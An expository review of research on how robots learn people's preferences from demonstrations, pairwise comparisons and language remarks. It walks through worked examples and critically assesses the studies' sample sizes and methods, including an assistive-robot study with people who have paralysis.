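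The person has to wait while the robot computes which question to ask. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) reports that choosing questions one at a time took between 79 and 189 seconds per question, depending on the task. Choosing ten at once cut this to between four and six seconds. The best method starts with 200 promising questions, then repeatedly finds the two most similar and drops the less informative one until ten are left. The drawback is that the robot can't use the first nine answers when it chooses the tenth question, so it usually needs more questions in total. Ten people answered 150 questions each, though about 70 were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for throwing a ball.

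A robot can also ask fewer questions if it begins with a few demonstrations. Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use demonstrations to form a rough first belief about the reward function, which leaves fewer possibilities for the comparisons to distinguish. In a later paper on combining the two kinds of feedback, Bıyık and colleagues proved that demonstrations should come first. The robot can adapt its questions to the demonstrations, but it has no control over what people demonstrate.

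If the robot starts from demonstrations, their mistakes become part of its belief. Suppose someone concentrates on keeping the cup upright and happens to move it close to a seated person each time. The robot may infer that the demonstrator prefers the cup to pass close to people, and it then uses its first few questions to correct that error.

### Finding out what the demonstrations missed

A robot can look for such gaps in the demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the coffee-carrying study described earlier, the program measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the cup's tilt hardly changes while its distance from the laptop varies widely, the person was probably controlling the tilt and neglecting the distance. What counts as wide differs between features, so the program compares each feature's variation with that in simulated demonstrations, some of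 which pursued the feature and some of which ignored it. A language model first removes features that don't matter for the task, such as the distance to an apple, because these vary widely too.

The robot then named the neglected feature and asked for more demonstrations. This improved the learned reward slightly, whereas unguided demonstrations made it slightly worse. But the gain depended on the program assuming that people had attended mainly to the named feature and giving more weight to that part of what they did. Without this assumption, the reward got worse by 0.017 even though people had heard the explanation. When the program made the same assumption in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

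The explanation didn't make demonstrating noticeably easier either. Average workload was 25.6 out of 100 with the explanation and 28.1 without guidance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People still had to guide the same arm through the same movement. Five of the 12 participants preferred the explanation and five preferred to watch the robot's current best attempt first, although those who watched often misjudged which feature was the problem.

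### Asking about the gaps

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) keeps this diagnosis but replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. People who neglected a feature the first time may well find it hard to demonstrate the second time, but to answer a comparison they only need to recognise what they like.

The robot divides the features into those that the demonstrations taught well, those that they left underspecified and those that are irrelevant to the task. It summarises its belief about the weights as a bell curve with a centre and a spread for each weight, and then edits each group differently. Here is an invented example:

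| Feature | Weight after the demonstrations | Diagnosis | Weight after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.6 ± 0.1 | Well taught | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance from the person | −0.3 ± 0.1 | Underspecified | No value favoured over another |
| Distance from the apple | 0.2 ± 0.1 | Irrelevant | 0 ± 0.11 |

The robot keeps its belief about the laptop and discards its belief about the person. For the apple, it moves the weight to zero and sets the spread according to a language model's confidence, which the program measures by asking GPT-5.2 ten times whether the feature matters. If nine of the ten answers are no, the belief is 90 per cent as precise as for a typical well-taught feature, so the spread is slightly wider than 0.1.

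Merker and colleagues call the result an informed prior. It needs no special rule for choosing questions, because almost all the remaining uncertainty is about the distance from the person, so the pairs that differ in that distance have the highest information gain.

Before the questions, the robot can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and add "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." The program then treats each answer as a judgement about that feature alone. In the formula for the probability of a choice, it multiplies each feature's contribution by an attention value, which is zero for every other feature.

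Asking about one feature at a time makes the answers easier to interpret, but it hides how the person trades one feature against another. Suppose the robot asks the two coffee drinkers to consider only clearance when they compare the detour with the short path. The careful user picks the detour 86 per cent of the time and the hurried user 65 per cent, because both like some clearance. The robot learns that clearance is good, but little about which user it has. The information gain falls from 0.16 to about 0.04 bits.

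#### The simulations

The tests used a simulated arm that carried either a coffee cup or a sharp utensil past obstacles. Four of each scene's eight features mattered. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the important features, then answered comparison questions. Merker and colleagues scored each method by the true reward of its 20 highest-rated movements. The standard baseline also started from the demonstrations and chose questions by information gain, so any improvement came from the edited belief.

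Across all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the informed prior scored 13.0 per cent higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. Its largest advantage, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in the utensil scene, when the demonstrations had ignored both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that only moved the irrelevant weights to zero did better than the standard method but worse than the full one, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding those misleading weights.

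The edit can also discard correct information. When the program wrongly classified a well-taught feature as underspecified, it reset a correct weight, so the robot started from a worse position and recovered as it received answers.

In the simulations, explanations helped at first, but with one neglected feature the score peaked after a few questions and then declined. The robot kept learning about the named feature but not how to balance it against the others, so it gave that feature too much weight. The obvious remedy is to widen the person's attention again once the robot has learned enough, but Merker and colleagues leave this to future work because it would require testing how people react to changing instructions.

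#### The study with people

Twelve people compared simulated movements of the coffee-carrying arm. Each worked under four conditions, with or without the informed prior and with or without the explanation. In each condition, they answered ten questions for a robot that had neglected the laptop and ten for one that had neglected the person, so everyone made 80 comparisons.

Both the prior and the explanation improved the learned reward. Each helped by about the same amount when used alone, and together they helped more than the two separate gains would suggest. Only the explanation lowered the workload, which the study measured as a plain average of the six NASA-TLX scales:

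| Condition | Workload (0–100) | Average rank (1 is most preferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Participants also found the questions easier to answer and understood their purpose better when they had the explanation. The informed prior changed neither, so it gave people a better robot without their noticing any difference in the questions. Participants tended to rank the explanation higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. One found it "definitely easier to teach the robot" when told what the robot was unsure about. Another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and a third liked being the one to balance the features. These last two wanted to express a trade-off that the instruction asked them to ignore, which matches the problem in the simulations.

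In the study, the robot always had a correct diagnosis for both the prior and the explanation. The demonstrations came from a simulated person and were the same for everyone. In a home, the robot would have to diagnose its owner's demonstrations, and a wrong diagnosis would distort its belief and direct the owner's attention to the wrong feature.

Participants also weren't teaching their own preferences. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright and low, and away from the laptop and the person, and showed them three good examples. The researchers then judged the learned reward by how close it came to their own formula, so the hurried coffee drinker would have counted as a bad teacher. The results show that people can pass on a goal more accurately in ten answers, but not that the robot would discover how two owners differ.

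### Are comparisons less work than demonstrations?

Merker and colleagues used the ratings from *Robots That Know What to Ask* to compare the workload of answering questions with that of guiding a real robot arm by hand. Both groups had 12 people and had heard which feature the robot was uncertain about.

| NASA-TLX score | Comparisons | Hands-on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
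| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Comparisons were clearly less physically demanding, and this was the only statistically significant difference. The gap of 27.9 points accounts for about two thirds of the difference in overall workload, because workload is the average of six scales and the gap moves that average by almost five points. The study found no evidence that comparisons are mentally easier or harder, but with 12 people in each group it could have missed a moderate difference.

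The ratings don't measure time, and demonstrations may take less of it. In each condition, people gave six demonstrations of about 17 seconds, or less than two minutes of guiding the arm. Twenty comparisons would take more than three minutes even at ten seconds each. The two groups also worked in different settings, one at a screen and the other beside a real robot.

### Asking which feature mattered

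The robot can also let a person choose freely and then ask for the reason, instead of using an explanation to direct them to a particular feature. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), people compared two ways of driving a simulated car, then picked the feature most responsible for their choice from a list of seven that included speed and distance to other cars.

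The program assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. A feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by how much the two movements differ on that feature. For the careful coffee drinker, clearance contributes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the choice between the detour and the short path, and speed contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Under the same choice formula as before, this user names clearance 73 per cent of the time. For the hurried user, the contributions are 0.6 and 1.6, so they name clearance 27 per cent of the time. The reason is as informative as the choice, and the two answers together provide 0.29 bits, compared with 0.16 for the choice alone.

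Ten students answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 comparisons with a follow-up question. In new traffic situations, they preferred the car trained with follow-up questions 74 per cent of the time. They rated the extra questions as useful, although answering them took more work. Basu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of comparisons rather than the same amount of time, so the study can't show whether 20 comparisons with follow-up questions are better than, say, 30 without.

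In a small pilot, people also chose between the two movements more consistently when they were then asked the reason for their choice. Based on the pilot, people would pick the better of two movements that differed in reward by half a point an estimated 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 69 per cent for ordinary comparisons. Part of the improvement probably comes from how the pairs were chosen, since the program picked movements that differed in only a few features so that the reason would be clear.

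People could also answer "I don't know", which improved learning in simulation because it removed guesses. But learning got much worse when the program tried to predict these answers and used the predictions to choose questions. Basu and colleagues suspect the cause was volume removal, their method for choosing questions.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) describes a program that also learns from what people leave out. If someone explains a choice by mentioning only the laptop, the program infers that the other differences didn't matter. It can then create extra examples by changing those features and keeping the person's answer. Both methods require features that people can recognise and name, which rules out most of the quantities inside a neural network.

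### Letting a language model screen the questions

Methods that choose questions by information gain use a formula for human choice to predict how hard each question is, and the formula may be wrong about a particular person. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) lets people say in words that a question was too hard, and uses a large language model to avoid similar ones. It ranks candidate questions by how close the person's choice would be to a coin toss, averaged over the weights that the robot still considers possible. It then gives the language model the person's earlier remarks and the highest-ranked questions, one at a time, and asks the person the first question that the model classifies as answerable.

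The same language model turns the person's opening instruction into an initial belief about the weights. It generates several sets of weights for concepts such as safety, speed and scenery, and the program treats weights close to these sets as more likely. Comparisons then update this belief.

In a route-planning test based on real maps, simulated users could answer about 64 per cent of all possible questions but only 43 per cent of the top-ranked ones. The ranking favours hard questions because it scores a question higher when the person is unsure of the answer, whereas information gain subtracts that uncertainty. Screening raised the share of answerable questions to 58 per cent. In a simulated household, where only about a fifth of the top-ranked questions were answerable, screening added just two or three usable answers over 30 questions.

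Screening only helps if the language model is better than chance at spotting answerable questions. Mahmud and colleagues require that the share of answerable questions it accepts and the share of unanswerable ones it rejects add up to more than one. Mistral-7B, a small model, failed on routes with 0.65 and 0.30, while Gemini 1.5 Pro passed with 0.72 and 0.62. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

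The opening instruction helped more when the user had answered few questions. After five comparisons of routes, the program without language predicted 79 per cent of a simulated user's choices correctly, while the versions with an instruction predicted between 85 and 88 per cent. The instruction had largely determined the relative sizes of the weights, and further comparisons hardly changed them. But in the household test, one model, GPT-4o-mini, inferred such wrong weights from some instructions that the resulting plans were, on average, nearly three times as far from the best possible cost as those made without language.

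The instructions were unusually complete. One asks for safe and scenic routes, with moderate attention to speed and little to time, which gives the language model most of the weights directly. Someone who only shouts about coffee on a laptop gives it much less information. The users were all simulated, and they found a question too hard whenever the two routes were nearly equal on what they cared about most. Real people may struggle for other reasons, such as fatigue or a confusing video, and only a study with real users could show whether the language model learns to avoid those questions too.

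## Saying what should change instead of choosing between two movements

In the methods so far, the person mostly chooses between movements, and any words supplement that choice. Some choices are hard because both movements have a fault. *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback* (Tien, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who wants a robot to move quickly but also to stay away from fragile objects. If one movement is fast but passes close to a glass, and the other is safe but slow, that person has to decide which fault is worse. They could instead watch a single movement and say "move farther from the glass".

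Researchers call this comparative language feedback, because the person compares the movement they were shown with a better one they have in mind. They name a feature and the direction in which it should change, without having to say how much that feature matters relative to others. But careful and hurried coffee drinkers differ in how they make that trade-off, so a robot that learns from remarks has to find it out in some other way.

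### What people say when they can say anything

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied how people teach when nobody tells them what kind of remark to make. They paired 208 people for a ten-round computer game. In each round, one player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the other player, the teacher, could see what the shapes were worth, and the teacher sent the learner chat messages after each round.

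| Kind of remark | Example | Share of rounds | What the remark is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | 63% | Everything the learner just collected |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | 34% | The feature it names |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | 6% | The shapes in that corner |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some teachers used several kinds of feedback in one round. Teachers tended to describe features at first and to move to praise and criticism as the learner improved.

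Sumers and colleagues then wrote programs that learn a reward function from all three kinds. The program estimates how positive a remark is and treats the result as a noisy measurement of reward:

positivity ≈ w·f

Here f lists the features the remark is about, and w lists the teacher's weights, which the program updates with Bayes' rule after every remark. Suppose the learner has collected two pink squares and a yellow circle. "Good job" raises the estimated value of both shapes, even if the teacher disliked the circle, while "Pink squares are good" raises only the estimated value of pink squares.

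A second version also learns from what people leave unsaid. It treats "pink circles" on its own as praise, and it lowers the weights of features that the teacher doesn't mention. When 148 new people taught the programs, this version earned 43 per cent of the available points on average, compared with 35 per cent for the literal version. Human learners earned 44 per cent, although they could also see their score after each round. A listener can therefore learn much from what a speaker chooses to mention. This was easy to do in the game because colours and shapes have common names, which could be recognised with a short word list.

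### Adding a reason to a comparison

In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) still ask people to choose between two clips, but let them explain their choice. People can type any reason into a text box or leave it empty, whereas Basu and colleagues' drivers had to pick a reason from a list. The language model GPT-4 identifies the features mentioned in the reason and labels each with whether the person was pleased and whether the value was high or low. If someone prefers a clip because the robot "moved at a slower pace", the result is speed, pleased, low.

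The program then searches the preferred clip for the stretch where the robot moved most slowly and trains the reward network to score that stretch higher. If the person had complained, the network would learn to score the matching stretch lower. This helps because a choice between two clips doesn't show which part of a clip decided it.

Holk and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without disturbing three people in its way. Two groups of 20 people took part, and each person made 20 comparisons. Only one group could add reasons, and its members did so for 61 per cent of their choices. The robot trained with reasons settled at a reward just above 0.8, and the other at around 0.6.

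Both groups made the same number of comparisons, so the result doesn't account for the time spent typing. The program also pooled each group's 400 answers to train a single robot, which could at best learn the preferences that the group's members shared.

Judged against a human reader, GPT-4 identified features correctly 86 per cent of the time and the person's attitude 77 per cent of the time. When it missed a feature, the program still had the plain comparison. About 12 per cent of the time it reported a feature the person had not mentioned, which is worse because the network then learns something false. Current language models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

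#### Reasons and misleading coincidences

A reason can also keep the robot from learning the wrong preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the reward network can fit all the answers by giving red boxes a higher reward. The robot then picks the wrong box when the colours change.

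Their method turns the movement and the reason ("the cube is larger") into lists of numbers, which can be pictured as arrows. It splits the movement's arrow into one part that runs along the reason's arrow and another at right angles to it. Training makes the first part account for the person's choice and pushes the second part towards giving both movements the same reward. Colour ends up in the second part, so it stops influencing the choice.

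In one test, a simulated arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. After the researchers swapped the colours, reward networks trained without reasons were correct on 54 to 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 82 per cent for the new method. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the new method still reached 78 per cent. People may therefore need to explain only some of their choices. The gain was smaller, from 71 to 77 per cent, when the networks trained on four tasks instead of two. A program wrote all the reasons, so they were always relevant and correct.

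### Teaching a robot what "farther" means

In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the person watches one movement instead of comparing two, types a remark such as "move farther from the stove", and goes on to the next. The article extends a conference paper, *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), with a method for choosing which movement to show.

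The robot first has to learn how words relate to movements. To teach it, the researchers pair up recorded movements and label each pair with a sentence describing the difference. If the second movement is faster, the sentence might be "move faster". The sentence doesn't express a preference, so the same recordings can serve people whether or not they like speed.

One neural network turns each movement into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model called T5 turns each sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. Earlier, φ stood for features that someone had chosen. Here the network works out the numbers itself, and they needn't have names. Since the lists have the same length, movements and sentences share one space, in which a movement is a point and a sentence is an arrow. Training tries to make the sentence's arrow point from the first movement, A, towards the second, B, by minimising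 the alignment loss:

−log σ(ψ·(φ_B − φ_A)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The dot product in the brackets multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it is positive when the two vectors point in roughly the same direction. A second term in the loss keeps the length of each φ from going much above 1 and the length of each ψ close to 1.

In an invented example, each movement is described by two numbers, its clearance from the laptop and its speed. Zero is a medium value for each. Movement A is at (−0.6, −0.2), so it passes close to the laptop and is a little slow. Movement B is at (0.1, −0.1). The step from A to B is (0.7, 0.1), which is mostly extra clearance.

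| Sentence | ψ | ψ·(φ_B − φ_A) | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Move farther from the laptop" | (1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| "Move faster" | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| "Move closer to the laptop" | (−1, 0) | −0.7 | 1.10 |

If this pair's label in the recordings is "move farther from the laptop", the loss is already fairly low. If the sentence's arrow still pointed the other way, the loss would be high, and training would turn the arrow around and shift the two movements.

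Hirota and colleagues tested the networks on movements and sentences held out of training. The arrows agreed in direction 85 per cent of the time in a simulated cube-lifting task and 83 per cent in a button-pressing task, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Two lessons from one remark

When a user watches movement A and says "move farther from the laptop", the program adds the remark's arrow to the movement's point:

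φ + ψ = (−0.6, −0.2) + (1, 0) = (0.4, −0.2)

This point represents an imagined movement that stays well away from the laptop but is otherwise the same. The robot never has to perform this movement, because the reward function takes points in the shared space as input. The program can then treat the remark as the answer to a comparison that nobody had to watch, and learn two things from it.

The explicit lesson is that the person prefers the imagined movement to the one they saw. The implicit lesson is that this change mattered more to them than others they could have asked for, such as "move faster". For that, the program samples other remarks, ψ′, from its collection and assumes that the person prefers φ + ψ to φ + ψ′. Both lessons use the Bradley–Terry model:

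P₁ = σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ))

P₂ = σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ + ψ′))

Here r is the reward function, a neural network. The program adjusts it to minimise −log P₁ − δ log P₂, averaged over all the remarks so far and the sampled alternatives. The number δ sets the weight of the implicit lesson.

The coffee drinkers show why the second lesson is useful. Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum. The careful user gives clearance a weight of 3 and speed a weight of 2, while the hurried user gives them weights of 1 and 4. The remark is "move farther from the laptop", the sampled alternative is "move faster", and δ is 1.

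| | Careful user's weights | Hurried user's weights |
|---|---|---|
| P₁: farther is better than the movement shown | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| P₂: farther is better than faster | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Penalty from the explicit lesson | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Penalty from the implicit lesson | 0.31 | 3.05 |
| Total penalty | 0.36 | 3.36 |

The explicit lesson barely helps tell the two users apart, because both like clearance. The earlier shout about coffee on the laptop had the same weakness. The implicit lesson clearly distinguishes them, since someone with the hurried user's weights would probably have asked for speed. In simulations, the two lessons together worked better than either alone.

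The implicit lesson assumes that people name the change they value most, but their remarks also depend on what they have just seen. If the arm is already moving as fast as it can and passes right over the keyboard, the hurried user will ask for clearance too. The program would then wrongly conclude that this user values clearance more than speed. Slow movements would correct the error, since the hurried user would ask for speed each time. In Hirota and colleagues' tests, the simulated users chose features by how much they valued each one and how far it was from ideal, and the method still learned their preferences.

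Another limitation is that training pushes every remark's arrow towards the same length, so the length can express little of the difference between "a bit farther" and "much farther". The robot learns the direction of the change but has to work out the amount from many remarks, whereas a push on the arm could show the amount directly.

### How much information a remark can carry

A comparison provides at most one bit, but if a person chooses among K different remarks, the limit rises to log₂ K bits, which is 2 bits for four remarks and 3 bits for eight. In Hirota and colleagues' study with a real robot, remarks could ask for more or less of each of three features, which gives six meanings and a limit of 2.6 bits. The researchers collected 496 sentences, which would allow almost 9 bits if they all meant different things, but most were paraphrases of one another.

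A remark only reaches the limit if the robot considers all the options equally likely beforehand and the person's preferences fully determine which one they choose. For this table, suppose that people name the change they really want most with the given probability and otherwise pick one of the others at random:

| Chance of the right answer | Information from a comparison | Information from one of six remarks |
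|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.88 bits |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 1.01 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.42 bits |

Noise lowers the values in both columns, but remarks keep a larger share of theirs. Being right half the time is no better than chance when comparing two movements, but it is much better than chance when naming the right change out of six, where guessing would succeed one time in six. People may be less reliable with six options than with two, though, and the robot can also misread the remark. Some remarks are also easy to predict. If almost everyone who sees the arm pass over a hot pan asks for more distance, hearing that request tells the robot very little about the person who made it.

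Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, make a stronger argument for language. They prove that informative remarks can make learning exponentially faster than a plain score. Their example is a problem with L steps and S options at each step, which works much like a combination lock. With four dials of ten digits each, the number of attempts grows roughly as follows:

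| Feedback after each attempt | Growth | Four-dial lock |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole combination is right | S^L | 10,000 |
| Which dial is the first wrong one | S × L | 40 |
| The correct digit for that dial | L | 4 |
| The whole combination | 1 | 1 |

"Move farther from the laptop" falls between the second and third rows, because it identifies what is wrong and the direction of the remedy but not the right distance. But the saving over comparisons would be much smaller than the table suggests, because a beginner learns almost nothing from each attempt at a lock that only opens or stays shut, while a good comparison can rule out a large share of the possible preferences.

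The proofs also rely on conditions that a home may not meet. The learner must be able to check each possible explanation against the remarks. The true explanation must be among those the learner considers, and on average it must fit the remarks at least as well as any other. A person who keeps complaining about speed when they are actually bothered by the noise would break the last condition. Xu and colleagues tested their method on language models playing Battleship and Minesweeper, where the remarks concern a hidden board rather than a person's preferences.

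### Three studies with a real robot

Hirota and colleagues ran three studies with ten people each. The same ten took part in the first two, for a total of 20 participants. A robot arm stood in front of a small kitchen set and had to take a spoon from a hook on the wall without passing over a pan on the stove. Participants typed their remarks, and the robot chose from 32 recorded movements.

In the first study, the robot started with a poor movement and, after each remark, switched to the recorded movement that best matched the requested change, without learning a reward function. Participants could make up to ten remarks and stop when they were satisfied. They rated the experience well, but one group was satisfied much sooner than the other. The researchers suspect that the 32 recorded movements didn't include what some people wanted. Simulations had also shown that, because the method doesn't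 retain earlier remarks, it can alternate between two good movements without ever finding the best one.

The second study tested remarks against comparisons as ways to learn a reward function. Each participant answered 20 queries with each method, and half of the participants started with comparisons. After every five queries, they rated from 1 to 5 the movement that ranked highest under the reward function learned so far.

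| Result | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Found it time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Found it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Found it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Participants took 11.3 per cent less time per query when they typed remarks than when they chose between two movements. They had only one movement to watch and did not have to decide between two that seemed about equally good. The time varied more between people with remarks, which Yang and colleagues attribute to thinking and Hirota and colleagues to the length of some sentences. Survey scores on questions such as how quickly the robot adapted and how much people trusted it were 23.9 per cent higher on average with remarks.

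Participants also rated the robot's best movement higher over the whole session when they gave remarks, and the difference was statistically significant. But these ratings dipped between the fifth and tenth remarks. With ten people, this could be chance, or participants may have been more lenient early on, when they had seen only five movements.

The third study tested active learning for remarks, in which the program picks each movement by its expected information gain. Survey scores were 8.3 per cent higher than with randomly chosen movements, but the improvement in ratings was not statistically significant. With 20 queries and only 32 movements, random selection covers most of the movements that active learning would pick.

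### Was it a fair contest?

The comparisons in the second study were random pairs, so they didn't benefit from the active learning described in the previous section. Choosing carefully would probably have helped comparisons more than it helped remarks, because 32 movements form almost 500 possible pairs. The study shows that remarks work better than random comparisons, but they have yet to be tested against well-chosen ones.

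The saving in time per query is also small. If a comparison takes 20 seconds, 11.3 per cent is a little over two seconds, or 45 seconds over the whole session. Speaking would increase the saving, as Hirota and colleagues point out, but the larger saving would have to come from needing fewer queries. The ratings suggest that fewer would be needed, but they don't measure how many comparisons would give an equally good robot.

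The studies also did not measure workload. The result for convenience suggests that some people found pressing one of two buttons easier than thinking of something to say, even though it took longer. Participants may have found making remarks easier than most people would. In the first two studies, their average age was 24, and they rated their experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5.

The task left little room for personal taste. Participants were instructed to have the robot pick up the spoon and avoid the pan, and could choose only its speed. The instructions also included sample remarks, "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon", which cover exactly the three features the robot had learned. The study is therefore a good test of whether people can convey a given goal in words the robot knows, but less informative about how they would express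 a preference in their own words.

### Remarks that the robot hasn't prepared for

Before the robot could understand those three features, the researchers had to record 321 movements and write a list of short remarks, which GPT-3.5 expanded to 496 sentences. They also wrote formulas for speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon to match the sentences with pairs of movements. This way of preparing the data needs hand-written features, although the learning method itself doesn't.

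Recording 321 movements would take almost 11 hours, assuming two minutes each. The same recordings could serve all users of this kitchen. Each session saves 45 seconds, so about 850 people would need to complete one before the time saved matched the recording time, although the better ratings are worth something too. A new kitchen with other objects may require new recordings, since the robot can't be relied on to understand remarks about objects that weren't in its training.

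People also say things that don't fit the format. "Go faster, but keep away from the pan" mentions two features, but the method is designed for one. Hirota and colleagues suggest having a language model split such remarks, which current models could probably do well. Their other example, "Be careful around that stove", is harder because it could mean more distance, less speed or a higher path, and different people could mean different things by it.

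Feedback that says what should change also leaves out general praise and criticism, which were the most common kind of feedback in Sumers and colleagues' game. Teachers used them more as the learner improved. "That was good" asks for no change, so it gives no direction in which to adjust the movement. A person who is happy with the movement has to find a fault anyway or say nothing, and the robot would get no signal that the movement was right.

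## Three ways of asking people with paralysis

The people who typed remarks for Hirota and colleagues' robot were mostly young and could write a sentence with little effort. Many of the people who would benefit most from a robot at home have severe disabilities. For someone with paralysis, even choosing between two videos can become tiring by the fortieth pair. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) measured this effort in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, the study of assistive robots mentioned earlier, by asking the same ten people for their preferences in three ways.

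All ten participants had paralysis affecting their arms and legs, from causes such as spinal cord injury and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. On a clinical scale of independence, they averaged 48 out of 91 points for movement and self-care, but 34 out of 35 for communication and social skills. They watched videos of a robot fetching things for a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen and bringing them to the user. The researchers wanted to know how fast the robot should move, how much distance it should keep and how often it should notify the user.

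| | Questionnaire | Free remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person did | Picked a level for the settings in seven situations | Watched the task in phases and said or typed anything | Chose between two combinations of settings |
| Average time | 4 min 10 s | 6 min 16 s | Stopped at 30 min |
| Amount completed | All | All | About 41 of 153 |

Dividing 30 minutes by 41 gives about 44 seconds per comparison, so the full set would have taken nearly two hours. A participant could have made eight comparisons in the time it took to give free remarks.

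Remarks also had a lower average workload than comparisons on all six NASA-TLX scales. The difference between remarks and the questionnaire was much smaller. Participants found remarks less mentally and physically demanding and thought they had done better with them, but the questionnaire took two minutes less and scored slightly better on effort and frustration.

Shankar and colleagues attribute those last two results to one participant, who gave remarks right after the comparisons and was still exhausted. Without that person, remarks did better on both scales. But the researchers balanced the order of the methods, so about two thirds of the participants used another method right after the comparisons, and tiredness may have affected other ratings too. With ten participants, the safest conclusion is that remarks and the questionnaire were about equally easy.

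### From a remark to a rule

A questionnaire gives the robot its settings directly, whereas a remark needs interpreting. Suppose a woman who has had a stroke says, "I don't like it rushing up to me." (The remark and the rules below are invented.)

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, first relates the remark to a clinical profile of the speaker. It uses the categories of the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a guide therapists use to describe a client's abilities, habits and surroundings. For each phase of the task, the model then writes a belief, such as "If the robot is entering her personal space, it should move slowly, because she can't easily move away," and collects the beliefs in one list.

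Next, the model turns the list into decision trees, one for each setting. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an instruction. The tree for speed might be:

- Is the robot within two metres of the user?
  - No: move at normal speed.
  - Yes: is it carrying something hot or sharp?
    - Yes: stop and ask before coming closer.
    - No: move at low speed.

The woman said nothing about hot or sharp objects, so a model that added the second question could misrepresent her preferences. A person can spot the addition by reading the tree, but not by reading the thousands of numbers in a reward network. The tree also doesn't specify what speed counts as "low", which is hard to settle in words alone.

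Language models can produce a different answer each time, so the program runs the whole process ten times. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scores the ten sets of trees. Shankar and colleagues chose a model from another company because language models tend to rate their own output more highly. GPT-5.1 checks that each question tests only one thing, that "yes" and "no" lead to separate branches, and that every path ends in a permitted instruction. The program keeps the set with the highest score. If none of the ten is perfect, it stops for a human review.

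### What the checks cover

GPT-5.1 checks only the form of the trees. If the first model swapped two branches, so that the robot sped up near the user, the tree could still get a perfect score. The researchers tested GPT-5.1 on 360 sets of trees with deliberate faults, and its scores were 97 per cent accurate, but those faults were all in the form of the trees too.

People had to check the meaning, so three occupational therapists rated the model's reasoning on a five-point scale. They gave it a four or a five 93 per cent of the time. Two other experts traced the 42 beliefs, about four per participant, and found that the trees represented every one correctly.

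Shankar and colleagues call this proof of safe translation, but 42 cases are too few to prove it. Even if the model got 7 per cent of beliefs wrong, it would have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 42 right. At that error rate, roughly one user in four would have at least one wrong rule. The tracing also started from the beliefs, so it couldn't catch a remark that the model had misunderstood.

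In 26 of their 30 ratings (87 per cent), the participants agreed that the chosen speed, distance and frequency of notifications suited them. The therapists also mostly agreed that the rules were safe and matched what people had asked for. But the participants had nothing to compare the rules with, and no robot had yet carried them out.

Nobody compared the results of the three methods. Shankar and colleagues explain that participants were too tired to finish the comparisons, and that remarks produce general rules while questionnaires produce settings for specific situations. The first reason doesn't apply to the questionnaire, which everyone finished. The researchers could have shown each participant two videos, one with the settings from the questionnaire and one with the rules from the remarks, and asked which they preferred. Without such a test, we don't know whether the two extra minutes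 produced a better robot.

The videos may also have made the robot seem more capable and less intimidating than it would be at home. A hidden operator controlled its arm, so it never fumbled. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which people reacted similarly to videos and real robots during simple tasks, but people may prefer a different distance when a real arm is moving beside their wheelchair. The researchers left out handing over objects and feeding, where mistakes could do more harm.

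### How many comparisons would have been enough?

The study used 153 comparisons because 18 options form 153 pairs. Hardly anyone would design a robot to ask about every pair. A knockout, in which the winner of each comparison advances, finds the best of 18 options in 17 comparisons if the person answers consistently. At 44 seconds each, that takes about 12 and a half minutes.

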